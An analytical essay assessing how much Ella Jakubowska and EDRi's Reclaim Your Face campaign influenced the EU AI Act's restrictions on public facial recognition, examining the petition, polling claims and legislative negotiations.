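# The influence and criticism of Ella Jakubowska's campaign against biometric surveillance

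## Who Ella Jakubowska is and what the campaign demanded

Ella Jakubowska is a digital rights advocate in Brussels and the Head of Policy of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of organisations that work on privacy, surveillance and free expression online. From 2020 she was a leading voice of Reclaim Your Face, a coalition that asked the European Union to ban "biometric mass surveillance", its term for the indiscriminate use of people's faces and bodies to watch them in public. The coalition campaigned through an official citizens' initiative and lobbied on the AI Act, the EU regulation on artificial intelligence that the European Commission proposed in 2021 and that became law in 2024. The Act restricts facial recognition in public spaces but leaves exceptions for the police, so the campaign got part of what it asked for. People still disagree about how much the campaign contributed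 to those restrictions and whether a full ban was the right demand.

### Jakubowska, EDRi and the coalition

Jakubowska worked on digital transformation at an international engineering and technology company, then took a master's degree in human rights. According to EDRi (2024), a chance trip to RightsCon in Tunis, a conference on technology and human rights, convinced her to work on digital rights. By October 2020 EDRi's *Our Team* page listed her as Policy and Campaigns Officer, in charge of advocacy on biometric technologies such as facial recognition. She became a policy adviser, then senior policy adviser, and in February 2024 Head of Policy. Her predecessor, Diego Naranjo, had announced in EDRi (2023) that he was leaving the organization after nine years.

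She appears to still hold the post. EDRi's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists her as Head of Policy as of April 2026, and EDRi's *Our Team* page did the same in July 2026. In the second half of 2025, she was also one of three managers who ran the organisation between executive directors. Biometrics has been only part of her job. Social Europe's author page *Ella Jakubowska* also credits her with leading EDRi's work on two other EU proposals, which concerned child sexual abuse material online and the exchange of information between police forces.

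In 2021 Politico put her among the 28 most influential people in EU technology policy. EDRi itself described her as "co-named", which suggests she shared the entry. The ranking is decent evidence that Brussels journalists had noticed her within about a year of the campaign's launch, but much weaker evidence that she had changed anything.

EDRi had 44 member organisations when the campaign began, according to Biometric Update's *Pace of EU live biometric surveillance regulation prompts Reclaim Your Face movement*. Its 2025 annual report lists 47 members, 12 affiliates and 9 observers, including the Chaos Computer Club in Germany, La Quadrature du Net in France and the Panoptykon Foundation in Poland. The Brussels office has about twenty staff. In some areas it coordinates the network and lobbies the EU institutions, while members lead most of the court cases and the mobilisation in their own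 countries. Jakubowska worked on the Brussels side, which matters when crediting results in, say, a German city or a French court.

Twelve European groups launched Reclaim Your Face in November 2020, according to *#ReclaimYourFace* (2020) by the American privacy organisation EPIC. The campaign's website lists Access Now, ARTICLE 19, Bits of Freedom, the Chaos Computer Club, the Portuguese group D3 and Digitalcourage among the organisations leading it. The coalition also included groups outside EDRi. AlgorithmWatch's *Reclaim Your Face* page lists AlgorithmWatch and its Swiss sister organisation as part of the movement, and neither is in EDRi's 2025 membership list. Beyond Europe, Amnesty International (2021) and more than 170 organisations signed an open letter calling for an outright ban on facial recognition that enables mass or discriminatory surveillance, with EDRi as one of the partners.

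Several people shared the work inside EDRi, too. Sarah Chander, a senior policy adviser who came from the anti-racism movement, led on artificial intelligence and discrimination, and she and Jakubowska wrote together about the AI Act. Andreea Belu ran campaigns and communications. Outside EDRi, Access Now (2022) reported that it had co-led the drafting of four papers on biometrics in the AI Act, including the one on identification in public spaces. Two of its staff, Daniel Leufer and Caterina Rodelli, edited Jakubowska's guide to the subject. The website about:intel is roughly right to say in its profile of Jakubowska that she "helps drive" the campaign.

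### How a camera identifies a passer-by

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, in FRA's *Remote biometric identification for law enforcement purposes*, describes remote biometric identification as identifying people at a distance by comparing their unique bodily attributes with a database. Facial recognition is the most common form. When police use it live in a street, the process runs roughly like this:

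1. The police compile a watchlist of people they want to find. Software turns each photograph into a template, a string of numbers that represents the face.
2. A camera films the street, and the software picks out each face in the video as a still image.
3. The software turns that image into a template in the same way.
4. It compares the new template with those on the watchlist and gives each comparison a similarity score.
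5. If a score passes a threshold, which someone has chosen in advance, the system sends an alert, and an officer may stop the person.

Lowering the threshold catches more of the people on the watchlist but also flags more strangers. A longer list also produces more false alerts. As a hypothetical example, suppose the software wrongly matches a stranger with any given entry once in a million comparisons. With 1,000 people on the list, each innocent passer-by has about a one in 1,000 chance of setting off an alert, so a station with 50,000 passengers a day will produce about 50 false alerts daily. With 10,000 people on the list, it will produce about 500.

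In EDRi's *Remote biometric identification* (2023), a guide she wrote for lawmakers, Jakubowska distinguished identification from unlocking a phone with a face, which uses similar software. The phone compares its owner's face with one template, which the owner stored there and which never leaves the device. Engineers call this verification, or one-to-one matching. Identification compares a face with many templates in a database that somebody else usually controls, and engineers call it one-to-many matching. Jakubowska thought even that label too mild for cameras in public. She preferred "many-to-many" because a system searching for a single suspect still has to scan everyone who walks past. AlgorithmWatch's *Biometric recognition systems* similarly notes that the police usually do not know whether the person they want is there, and that they process the data of everyone who is.

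Lawmakers struggled to define "remote" because no particular distance makes a system remote. Jakubowska's definition combined distance with what the person could know. A traveller who registers her face at home and then steps up to an airport kiosk is not being remotely identified, since the kiosk scans only her. If the same software runs in ceiling cameras that flag anyone who has not registered, the identification is remote, because the cameras scan the whole hall and nobody there can really refuse.

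The AI Act distinguishes "real-time" identification, as people pass the camera, from "post" identification, when someone runs the software on recorded footage hours or months later. Many police forces already searched recorded footage routinely when the debate began. An October 2021 study for the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament (Greens/EFA, 2021) found that 11 of the 27 member states were using facial recognition against biometric databases in investigations, and that seven more were expected to do so. Live use was mostly experimental and local. A ban on live identification alone would therefore not have affected most existing police practice.

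### What the campaign meant by biometric mass surveillance

"Biometric mass surveillance" is the campaign's own term, and it covers more than the AI Act's "remote biometric identification". In EDRi's *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* (2024), Jakubowska defined it as an umbrella term for ways of using biometric data to surveil people "in an untargeted or arbitrarily-targeted way". The campaign applied it to identification in public spaces, but also to software that claims to read emotions and software that sorts people by gender or ethnicity from their looks, neither of which needs to identify anyone. For example, the campaign objected to billboards that guess the age and sex of the person in front of them and pick an advertisement to match. On its website, the campaign also links the term to predictive policing, government face databases, experiments on migrants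 at borders and the scraping of photographs from social media.

The words "arbitrarily-targeted" also extend the term to some scans of individuals. Jakubowska's guide counts police use of fingerprint scanners as biometric mass surveillance if officers use them disproportionately on migrants, even though they scan one person at a time.

The guide defines remote identification in public as mass surveillance in every case, because everyone in view gets scanned. The Greens/EFA study was more cautious at the outset. It treated remote identification as something that could become mass surveillance if nobody checked it, and set out to examine in which cases it had, although its recommendations ended up close to EDRi's. Much of the later dispute over a full ban is about this difference. Under the campaign's definition, even a search for one missing child is mass surveillance, though with a sympathetic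 purpose. People who think the purpose and limits of a search decide what kind of surveillance it is will want to argue about safeguards.

By January 2023, when the guide appeared, EDRi wanted the AI Act to prohibit all remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, live or retrospective, by anyone, with no exceptions. Jakubowska wrote that any exception would be "like drilling a hole in a bucket". The ban would have covered shops, stadiums and libraries as well as streets, including places that charge for entry, and it would have applied to supermarkets and local councils as well as the police. EDRi's proposed amendment also covered online spaces and would have banned the sale of such systems as well as their use. EDRi also asked for bans on emotion recognition, automated analysis of behaviour and much biometric categorisation. It did not object to face unlocking on phones,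 or to passport gates that check travellers against the chip in their passport, provided they followed data protection law.

### Four positions in the debate

By 2021, according to the Greens/EFA study, people in European politics had settled into four camps on remote biometric identification.

Some politicians actively promoted biometric surveillance. The study's main example is Christian Estrosi, the mayor of Nice, who repeatedly challenged the French data protection authority over his city's cameras. It also cites Pieter De Crem, a former Belgian interior minister who favoured live facial recognition. The study found little sign of this view in mainstream EU discussion.

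The European Commission, many technology companies and, in Parliament, the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) supported the technology with safeguards. In their view, the technology has legitimate uses, and the law should set limits on them.

Others wanted a moratorium. In January 2021 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider one, and the Council of Europe, a human rights body separate from the EU, called for one on live facial recognition. They argued that governments should wait as a precaution because too much was unknown.

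The last camp wanted an outright ban. The study places EDRi and its coalition in this camp, along with the European Data Protection Supervisor (who oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data), the Greens, and some members of the left, socialist and liberal groups. Supporters of a ban differed from supporters of a moratorium only in believing that enough was already known and that no further testing could make the technology compatible with fundamental rights.

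The study lists the Council of Europe under both the moratorium and the ban, and it was written for the Greens/EFA group, the most vocal supporter of a ban in Parliament. Its scheme also has no category for what the AI Act eventually adopted, a ban with exceptions, which a supporter can present as a strict prohibition and a campaigner as permission subject to procedural conditions. Still, the scheme places Reclaim Your Face well enough, at the far end of the range but alongside an EU watchdog and members of several parliamentary groups.

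### How the EU makes a law, and how to judge influence on one

For a law like the AI Act, the Commission writes the proposal. The Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, then each work out their own version. In Parliament, a few lead members draft amendments, committees negotiate over them and the full chamber votes. Negotiators from the Parliament and the Council then agree on a single text in closed meetings called trilogues, which the Commission also attends. Both institutions must approve the result. The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021, the Council settled its position in December 2022, the Parliament voted on its position in June 2023, and both institutions formally approved the final text in 2024. Campaigners can lobby at every stage but have no vote, and changes they win in Parliament can be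 lost in the trilogues.

This makes influence easier to claim than to prove. For example, Jakubowska wrote in her May 2024 article that the Commission's first draft had proposed to ban some public facial recognition, "showing that lawmakers were already listening" to Reclaim Your Face. That may be true, but the Commission had already discussed remote biometric identification in its white paper on AI in February 2020, nine months before the campaign launched. The scandal over Clearview AI broke around the same time. The American company had collected faces from social media, and its leaked client list included police forces across Europe. The Greens/EFA study calls that affair probably the turning point of the European debate. Several American cities had also banned police use of facial recognition. Any of these could have led the Commission to propose a partial ban without pressure from campaigners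 in Brussels.

If a law includes something a campaigner demanded, that does not by itself show that the campaigner caused its inclusion. The case for influence is stronger if the demand came before lawmakers took an interest in the matter, if the legal text follows the campaign's particular wording or includes a feature nobody else was asking for, or if people who took part in the decision and have no reason to flatter the campaign say that it moved them. The case is weaker if more powerful actors wanted the same thing at the same time. Crediting Jakubowska herself, rather than the coalition, requires evidence of something she did, such as a text she drafted, a meeting she attended, or an argument that lawmakers took from her.

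## The citizens' initiative, the press and public opinion

Reclaim Your Face began by asking the public to sign a European Citizens' Initiative, an official EU petition. If the organisers collect a million valid signatures, with minimum numbers in at least seven countries, the Commission has to meet them and give a formal answer, though it does not have to propose the law they want. The European Commission (2021) registered the campaign's initiative on 7 January 2021. EDRi's *From 'trustworthy AI' to curtailing harmful uses* counts registration itself as a gain, because the Commission had to acknowledge publicly that it had the power to act on biometric mass surveillance. The gain was modest, since registration mainly confirms that a proposal is not clearly outside the Commission's powers and does not commit the Commission to anything.

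### The signatures

Signature collection opened on 17 February 2021 and was due to last a year. Because of the pandemic, the Commission extended it to 1 August 2022, according to Reclaim Your Face's *Why a European Citizens' Initiative?*. Reclaim Your Face's *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022) puts the final count at almost 80,000, or 8% of the signatures required. Almost 30,000 came from Germany, where the Chaos Computer Club, Digitale Gesellschaft and Digitalcourage led the campaign. Even there, the initiative got less than half the national minimum of 67,680.

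The organisers blamed the shortfall partly on their refusal, on principle, to buy targeted advertising on social media. They noted that only six of the 90 initiatives ever started had reached a million signatures, all with the help of such advertising. The pandemic also kept them off the streets for much of the period. Once they could meet people again, they trained over 80 volunteers, and activists collected signatures on paper in Portugal, Italy, Germany, Czechia and Greece.

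Both explanations are plausible, and there are others. The campaign had little money. Its published funding list, which runs to August 2021, totals about €47,000, nearly all from EDRi. EU rules also required signatories to give their full name, nationality and, depending on the country, either their address and date of birth or a personal identification number. This probably discouraged some of the people the petition was aimed at, who worry about their data.

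The organisers estimated that the coalition's 76 organisations represented over half a million supporters. Even if every signature came from those supporters, fewer than one in six of them signed. Most citizens' initiatives fall short of the required million signatures, but a campaign with wide public demand would probably have done better among its own supporters.

The organisers still claimed political success. They quoted an unnamed insider at the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, who called the petition the "most politically powerful ECI ever". This is weak evidence, especially since the source is anonymous and the organisers published the praise themselves. A better argument is that reaching a million signatures mattered less as time went on. The initiative asked the Commission to propose a law, and two months after collection opened, the Commission proposed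 the AI Act, which included a partial ban. From then on the campaign needed votes in the Parliament and the Council, and even a successful initiative does not bind either institution. EDRi's *ECI* had already described the petition as a tool for the network's advocacy and a way to take the debate to the people affected.

The initiative's two official representatives were Diego Naranjo, Jakubowska's predecessor as Head of Policy, and Riccardo Coluccini, who also joined a complaint against Clearview AI in Italy. Jakubowska spoke for the initiative in public, for example in the press release that appears in EUbusiness' *EDRi network launches public initiative against biometric mass surveillance* (2021).

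In Social Europe's *European Parliament on AI Act* (2023), Sarah Chander and Jakubowska wrote that members of Parliament had heard "the voices of more than 250,000 people" who wanted public spaces free of biometric mass surveillance. They did not explain the figure. It is more than three times the initiative's total of almost 80,000, so it cannot be a count of those signatures, and it is about half the number of supporters that the coalition claimed in 2022. It may combine several petitions. For now, the initiative's total is the only one of these figures with a clear meaning.

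### Jakubowska's articles and interviews

Jakubowska or her editors timed her articles to the legislative calendar. *Retrospective facial recognition surveillance conceals human rights abuses in plain sight*, which she wrote with Hajira Maryam and Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International, appeared in Euronews in April 2023, two months before the Parliament voted on its position. It discussed identification from recorded footage. The Social Europe article followed on 19 June, five days after the vote. In November, during the trilogues, Jakubowska (2023) argued for a full ban in another Euronews article, *The EU wants to make facial recognition history*, which she wrote alone.

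All of these are opinion articles, and Euronews printed its usual disclaimer on both of hers. Editors gave her space when lawmakers might be reading, but the articles are not evidence that any lawmaker read them or that reporters treated her as an authority.

Her most interesting appearance was on a podcast from the Martens Centre, the think tank of the EPP, whose group in Parliament later tried to soften the ban. Dimitar Lilkov hosted her on 11 May 2021, three weeks after the Commission published its proposal. *AI and Biometric Mass Surveillance with Ella Jakubowska* (Lilkov, 2021) used the campaign's term in its title. The EPP's later conduct suggests that she did not win over many of its members, but she had reached an audience that was not already on her side.

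EDRi counted 25 mentions of itself in the first round of coverage of the April 2021 proposal for the AI Act, in outlets that included Politico, Euronews, Reuters, the *Economist* and the *New York Times*. Those mentions concern the organisation and the whole Act, so they do not measure how often journalists consulted Jakubowska or wrote about facial recognition. EDRi also reported that its live commentary on Twitter had helped to bring 164,700 impressions in a day, and 100 new followers.

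### How the campaign's words spread

EDRi was using the term "biometric mass surveillance" by May 2020, half a year before the campaign launched. Statewatch reproduced EDRi's call for governments to ban such technologies "in both law and practice". EUbusiness (2020) carried a press release in which Naranjo used the term and compared living under the cameras to a "perpetual police lineup". It is unclear who coined the term, but the coalition took it from EDRi.

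The press took up the term "biometric mass surveillance" early in 2021. The trade site Biometric Update used it in the headline *EU Citizens Initiative calls for ban on biometric mass surveillance systems*, though the initiative's official title contained the same words. Reuters went a little further on 17 February. Its report on the start of signature collection said that civil rights groups wanted the EU "to ban biometric mass surveillance", without quotation marks around the term. This was a small but real success, since the agency could easily have written "facial recognition" instead.

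Among politicians, the Greens/EFA group used the term most eagerly. It released a video, *Ban Biometric Mass Surveillance In Public Spaces!* (2021), two weeks before signature collection began, and put the term in the title of its October 2021 study. Statewatch (2021) reported that the group's members Patrick Breyer and Saskia Bricmont helped to present the study. The campaign's website lists as supporters four members of Parliament, two from the Greens/EFA and two from the Left, along with the German and Czech Pirate parties and the youth wing of the German Social Democrats, most of whom probably already agreed with the campaign.

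Others accepted much of the demand but worded it differently. After Parliament voted in October 2021 on a non-binding report about AI in policing, Greens/EFA announced in a German headline that Parliament had voted to ban biometric mass surveillance. According to the same press release, the report called for a ban on police processing of biometric data that would lead to mass surveillance in publicly accessible places. This wording leaves room to argue that a particular system does not lead to mass surveillance, whereas the campaign's definition counts any identification of people in public as mass surveillance.

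A month later the new German coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats promised to rule out "biometric recognition in public", again without using the campaign's term. Biometric Update, citing Politico, reported that Belgium and Slovakia had already expressed support for the EU's proposals. Related wording was still in use in July 2026, when *Nein zu biometrischen Massenerkennungssystemen* (Bünger, Vogtschmidt and colleagues, 2026), a motion from the German party Die Linke, opposed "biometric mass recognition systems".

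Parliament moved from "moratorium" to "ban" during 2021. In January it was still asking the Commission to consider a moratorium. In June the European Data Protection Supervisor and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, called for a ban, and in October Parliament did too. EDRi had demanded a ban since May 2020, before any of them, which is some evidence of its influence. However, the data protection authorities carry more weight in Brussels than a petition does, and Parliament may have followed them instead. AlgorithmWatch's *Open letter calling for a global ban on biometric recognition technologies* shows that the international letter Amnesty International signed also used the words "outright ban". Italy adopted only a temporary ban, which amounts to a moratorium.

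Asress Gikay, a law lecturer at Brunel University London who opposes a full ban, wrote around the end of the trilogues that campaigners had strongly influenced the EU by depicting live facial recognition as "Orwellian". He had no reason to flatter them, but he was an outside observer, and his main evidence was a 2022 letter from 12 organisations to the Council. Jakubowska did mention George Orwell's nightmares in a November 2023 article. In the same article, she wrote that the AI Act could stop companies and authorities from treating everyone as "walking barcodes". That phrase is more memorable than "biometric mass surveillance", but there is little sign that politicians or reporters adopted it.

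### What people told pollsters

In the annex to the initiative, the organisers of Reclaim Your Face wrote that 83% of Europeans opposed giving data about their faces to the authorities and 94% opposed giving it to private companies. The figures came from a 2019 survey of more than 35,000 people by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). The agency listed eight kinds of personal information, from home address to facial image, and asked people which they would be willing to provide to use a service. According to FRA's *Your rights matter* (2020), 6% selected the facial image for a private company. *EU Citizens Reluctant to Share their Biometric Data with Public Authorities* (2020) gives the figure for public administration as 17%. The campaign evidently got its figures by subtracting these percentages from 100.

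This counts everyone who left a box empty as an opponent. By the same method, 37% of Europeans oppose giving the public administration their home address, and 62% oppose telling a company their date of birth. People also had to imagine handing over a picture of themselves in exchange for a service, which has nothing to do with police cameras. FRA had published the exact wording in June 2020, half a year before the Commission registered the initiative, so the organisers could have described the result accurately.

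Joanna Goodey, the agency's head of research, said at a panel in March 2020 that people tend to accept facial recognition when asked about terrorism but object when asked about their own data.

A YouGov poll from March 2021 was closer to the campaign's subject. *Majority of Respondents to European Poll and Greens/EFA Call on Commission* (2021), by the Pirate Party politician Patrick Breyer, reports that 55% of respondents in ten EU countries who took a position opposed facial recognition in public spaces, and 61% of those aged 18 to 34. It does not give the wording of the question, the sample size or the share of people who took no position. If 30% had no view, the opponents would make up less than 40% of the whole sample. Breyer's *Poll* describes a YouGov poll on the scanning of private messages, which he commissioned at about the same time and which covered 10,265 people in ten EU countries.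 The two sets of results may come from the same survey.

Critics of a ban prefer to cite a British survey, *Beyond face value* (2019), which YouGov conducted with 4,109 adults for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a body that studies the social effects of data and AI. Gikay cites its finding that 71% agreed the police should be able to use facial recognition in public spaces "provided it helps reduce crime". He mentions the condition but leaves out that 55% wanted the government to limit police use to specific circumstances, and that 29% were uncomfortable with a scenario of police use. The survey is about equally good evidence against a full ban and against letting the police decide for themselves when to use the technology.

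A survey by IE University in Madrid shows that the Fundamental Rights Agency's (FRA) figures are a poor guide to views on policing. According to Biometric Update's *75% of Europeans support police and military use of AI* (2024), about three quarters of the more than 3,000 people surveyed in ten European countries supported the use of AI by police and the military, including facial recognition. Support was highest in Romania and Poland, at about 84%. In FRA's survey, only 9% of people in those two countries had been willing to give the public administration a facial image. People probably distinguish between giving up their own picture and letting the police look for somebody else, since opinion is unlikely to have shifted that much in five years.

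Many of the recent polls come from Britain, where the AI Act does not apply. The Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) surveyed 3,920 people in England and Wales in January 2025. Ipsos' *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets* reports a February 2026 poll of 970 adults there, conducted with the *Daily Mail*. Tarre's *UK poll finds strong support for facial recognition* (2026) covers an industry poll of 2,000 UK adults.

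| Poll | What people had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* | Facial recognition in policing | 64% support, 11% oppose |
| Same survey | A police van that scans passers-by for suspects | 88% find it acceptable at least sometimes |
| Same survey | A list of possible concerns | 68% pick misuse or hacking, 7% pick none |
| Ipsos | 40 new vans to identify wanted criminals | 64% support, 17% oppose |
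| Same poll | Less privacy in public if it helps catch criminals, or privacy first | 53% accept the loss, 24% put privacy first |
| Tarre | Use by police and security forces | 73% support |

Support for the police fell by 11 points in the Ipsos poll when people had to weigh it against privacy. In the Home Office survey, almost everybody had some concern, including most supporters. These results explain how Jaffer (2026), in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*, could report in August that most Londoners had concerns about live facial recognition, two months after the industry poll found strong support for it.

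Concern also varies between ethnic groups. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* found that 39% of the general population were concerned about facial recognition in policing, compared with 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people.

In Britain, probably only a minority support a ban without exceptions, although many people want limits. There is less evidence from the EU, but it does not support the campaign's 83% figure.

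None of these polls can show whether the campaign changed anyone's mind. Pollsters would have needed to ask people in the EU the same question before November 2020 and again later, ideally in countries with and without an active campaign. There is no good baseline, as FRA noted in *Fundamental rights implications of using live facial recognition* that nobody had assessed in detail, across the EU, how intrusive people found the technology. The Ada Lovelace Institute has repeated its more recent survey, but only in Britain and only after the campaign had started (Modhvadia, 2025, *How do people feel about AI?*). The fall from 71% in 2019 to 64% in 2025 may not reflect growing doubt among the British, because the 2019 statement included a reduction in crime, while the Home Office's question mentioned no benefit.

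## What the campaign changed in the AI Act

### From no bans to a partial ban

The European Commission's white paper on AI of February 2020 proposed stricter rules for riskier systems but no prohibitions. The Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 devoted Article 5 to prohibitions, including a ban on live facial recognition by the police in public spaces. The ban had exceptions for terrorism, missing children, public security emergencies and a long list of crimes. Jakubowska complained in EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023) that the list even included smuggling exotic plants. The ban did not cover private companies or searches of recorded footage.

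EDRi claimed much of the credit for the change. It wrote that several Commission staff had said, publicly and in private, that Article 5 would not exist without civil society campaigning, including the attention drawn by the citizens' initiative. It also quoted a member of Commissioner Margrethe Vestager's private office, who said of the NGOs' influence, "I would not have imagined this a year ago". EDRi named none of these people, and officials have reasons to be polite to campaigners. Still, these officials were in a position to know, and the claim about Article 5 is fairly specific. If it is true, the credit belongs to civil society as a whole. Access Now, for example, had sat on the Commission's expert group on AI and argued there for legal limits instead of ethical guidelines well before Reclaim Your Face existed.

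The rest of EDRi's evidence is weaker. It listed four phrases that the draft shared with its own texts, but three of them concern discrimination or access to services. The fourth, "mass surveillance in publicly accessible spaces", is too ordinary to show who wrote it first. EDRi also mentioned a letter in which 116 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) supported its broad call for "red lines" on AI. When the draft came out, only 40 of the 705 members asked the Commission to ban facial recognition in public outright, according to Biometric Update's *European data protection regulator argues biometric surveillance restrictions not strong enough*. Finally, EDRi wrote that "almost half" of Parliament had backed the campaign in a key vote, but it did not identify the vote, and the 283 members it counted were 40% of the total.

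### How Parliament came to support a ban

Parliament's first important vote came in October 2021, on the non-binding report about AI in policing. Some members tried to delete its call for a ban on police mass surveillance with biometric data. They lost by 403 votes to 259, with 30 abstentions, according to figures from Patrick Breyer in Biometric Update's *European Parliament wants to keep option for biometrics surveillance ban*. Parliament then adopted the whole report by 377 to 248, with 62 abstentions, so the call for a ban had more support than the report as a whole.

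The resolution was less absolute than the campaign's position. According to Inside Privacy (2021), a law firm's blog, Parliament wanted to ban police facial recognition until the technology respected fundamental rights and gave unbiased results, the law provided strict safeguards, and there was evidence that the police needed it. This was closer to a moratorium than to a permanent ban, which Parliament wanted only for automated analysis of other features, such as people's gait or voice. Still, the vote showed that most members were willing to go further than the Commission.

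Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal group Renew, steered the AI Act through Parliament as co-rapporteurs, or lead members. Early in 2022 Tudorache opposed a full ban because he thought facial recognition had a legitimate role in police work. In May, campaigners from Italy, Germany, France and Belgium met both of them, and 53 organisations signed an open letter with five demands. After the meeting, Tudorache announced that he would propose a more comprehensive ban. In its headline on the news, Reclaim Your Face wrote that the coalition and the 53 organisations had "made it".

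This is the campaign's best single piece of evidence, since a named and powerful lawmaker changed his position just after campaigners had met him. But he had other reasons to change it. The campaign's own article says he had listened to colleagues in most of the political groups, and its claim that the campaign had influenced those colleagues is an inference. In September he told Politico that "the mood has changed" and that most of Renew now supported a ban, according to Biometric Update's *EU parliament majority now in favor of banning AI surveillance in public*. The Greens and the social democrats already supported one. As a rapporteur, Tudorache needed a majority, and he could see that it favoured a ban. He also said his group had come to think police exemptions would be too hard to control. Campaigners had been making much the same argument, so they may have influenced him through his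 colleagues as well as directly.

In November 2022, ten MEPs hosted 20 organisations from the coalition in Parliament. Patrick Breyer's *EU lawmakers and civil society call on Member States* describes the meeting, at which EDRi spoke first. Benifei promised to do his best to get a complete ban into Parliament's text, covering public and private users, live and retrospective identification, and the exceptions for criminal investigations. These match the first three demands in the open letter. He may have been trying to please the audience at the campaign's own event, but campaigners could now hold him to a public promise. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, was less hopeful. She told the organisations that national governments wanted these tools and were the ones to put pressure on.

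### The vote of 14 June 2023

In May 2023 the two lead committees approved a compromise that members from all seven political groups had negotiated. It banned live biometric identification in public without exceptions, for companies as well as the police. It also banned retrospective identification, but let the police use it if a judge authorised them. The other bans covered:

- sorting people by sensitive characteristics such as skin colour or gender;
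- emotion recognition by police, border authorities, employers and schools;
- scraping photographs to build facial recognition databases.

Just before the full Parliament voted on 14 June, the EPP tried unsuccessfully to remove or weaken the ban on facial recognition in public, citing public safety. The final text received 499 votes in favour, and the majorities in the separate votes on biometrics ranged from 38 to 94. Jakubowska called this "neither a knife-edge, nor a landslide", which is fair, although about 20 members could have reversed the closest result by switching sides. An attempt to add a ban on behavioural profiling in public, which France was planning to use at the Paris Olympics, lost by 27 votes.

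Jakubowska described the vote as the campaign's biggest achievement so far and wrote that Parliament had "listened closely to all of our demands". This overstated both Parliament's responsiveness and the campaign's success, since Parliament had kept the police exception for recorded footage, which EDRi opposed, and rejected several of the network's other proposals, including one to protect migrants at borders. Parliament adopted the committees' compromise word for word, so any influence the campaign had on the content came during the preceding year and a half of negotiations. At the vote itself, supporters only had to keep the majority together.

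### What the governments took back

The Council had been moving in the opposite direction since 2021. Biometric Update's *Mass biometric surveillance in the EU* reports that in November of that year Slovenia, then chair of the Council, circulated a text that widened the police exceptions and let private companies run such systems for the police. The position the governments adopted in December 2022 also had wider exceptions and weaker safeguards than the Commission's draft.

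*France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) provides the best evidence of how the governments negotiated. It draws on more than 100 documents from closed meetings of their ambassadors. In November 2022 France told the others that the exclusion of security and defence from the Act "must be maintained at all costs", and eight governments later supported it. A year later France and six others tried to lengthen the list of crimes for which police could use live facial recognition. A source on Parliament's side said the battle over the national security exclusion was "one of the toughest" and that their side lost it.

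The last round of trilogue talks began on 6 December 2023. According to one official who was there, the negotiators reached the prohibitions at six in the morning, after working through the night. Henning published the Council's proposed text in *The Member States' Wish List* and relayed a report that Tudorache and Iratxe García Pérez, who led the social democrats in Parliament, had supported the Council's demands for at least part of the talks. García Pérez's party governed Spain, which chaired the Council and wanted a deal. Benifei resisted the demands. If the report is right, Tudorache's conversion the year before helped the campaign less than it had seemed to.

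A comparison of the leaked text with the final law shows what Parliament's negotiators saved:

- The Council wanted to let police in urgent cases use live identification for 48 hours before requesting authorisation. The final limit is 24 hours.
- Its list of crimes had 19 entries, and the final list has 16.
- It wanted no authorisation at all for searches of recorded footage, only notification. The final law requires authorisation in many cases.
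- It would have let police sort people by race, religion or political opinion if these had a direct link to a specific crime. The final ban drops that clause, though it still exempts some police work.

The Council won the main dispute, over exceptions for live identification. It also got its ban on emotion recognition, limited to workplaces and education, almost word for word. Parliament made real gains, but it is hard to credit the campaign with most of them, because the campaign had asked for no exceptions rather than for shorter deadlines and fewer qualifying crimes.

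### What Article 5 prohibits

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current text. Article 5 bans live remote biometric identification for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces, unless it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- to search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons;
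- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- to locate or identify a suspect in one of the 16 listed kinds of crime, such as murder, rape or "environmental crime", if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in that country.

Even then, the police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for. They must first assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database, although in an emergency they can register it later. A court or an independent administrative authority must authorise each use in advance. In urgent cases, the police can start without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results. A match alone cannot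 be the basis for a decision that harms a person's legal position.

Police may also rely on these exceptions only if their country has passed a law that allows live identification in public spaces and sets detailed rules for it. That law may allow fewer uses than the Act does.

The Act leaves two larger gaps. The ban covers only law enforcement, so it does not apply to shops and stadiums, although data protection law still restricts them. The whole Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

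The rule is weaker for recorded footage. The Act treats retrospective identification as "high-risk", meaning it is legal under certain conditions. Article 26 (reproduced in SpringLex, 2024) requires police to request authorisation to search footage for a particular suspect or convicted person, but they can request it shortly after they start. The suspected crime does not have to be on the list of 16. Police need no authorisation to identify a potential suspect for the first time if verifiable facts directly link the search to the offence. This exemption is large, because identifying an unknown person on a recording must be one of the most common reasons to run such a search.

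The table compares the outcome with the five demands in the open letter of May 2022.

| Demand | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Ban use by private as well as public bodies | Accepted | Rejected: the ban covers law enforcement only |
| Ban both live and retrospective identification | Mostly accepted: police may search footage with a judge's permission | Live only; retrospective use is high-risk |
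| Delete the exceptions for live identification | Accepted | Rejected |
| Ban discriminatory or manipulative categorisation | Largely accepted | Partly accepted: covers race, religion, politics, union membership and sexuality, but not gender, and exempts some police work |
| Address the risks of emotion recognition | Ban for police, borders, work and education | Ban for work and education only, except for medical or safety reasons |

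The campaign got most of what it wanted from Parliament and lost much of it in the trilogue. The final Act also bans AI systems that build facial recognition databases by scraping photographs indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV. The Commission's draft had no such ban, and the campaign had long objected to scraping. But the ban was not among the campaign's five demands, and the Council's leaked text already contained it. The ban probably had few opponents after the Clearview AI scandal.

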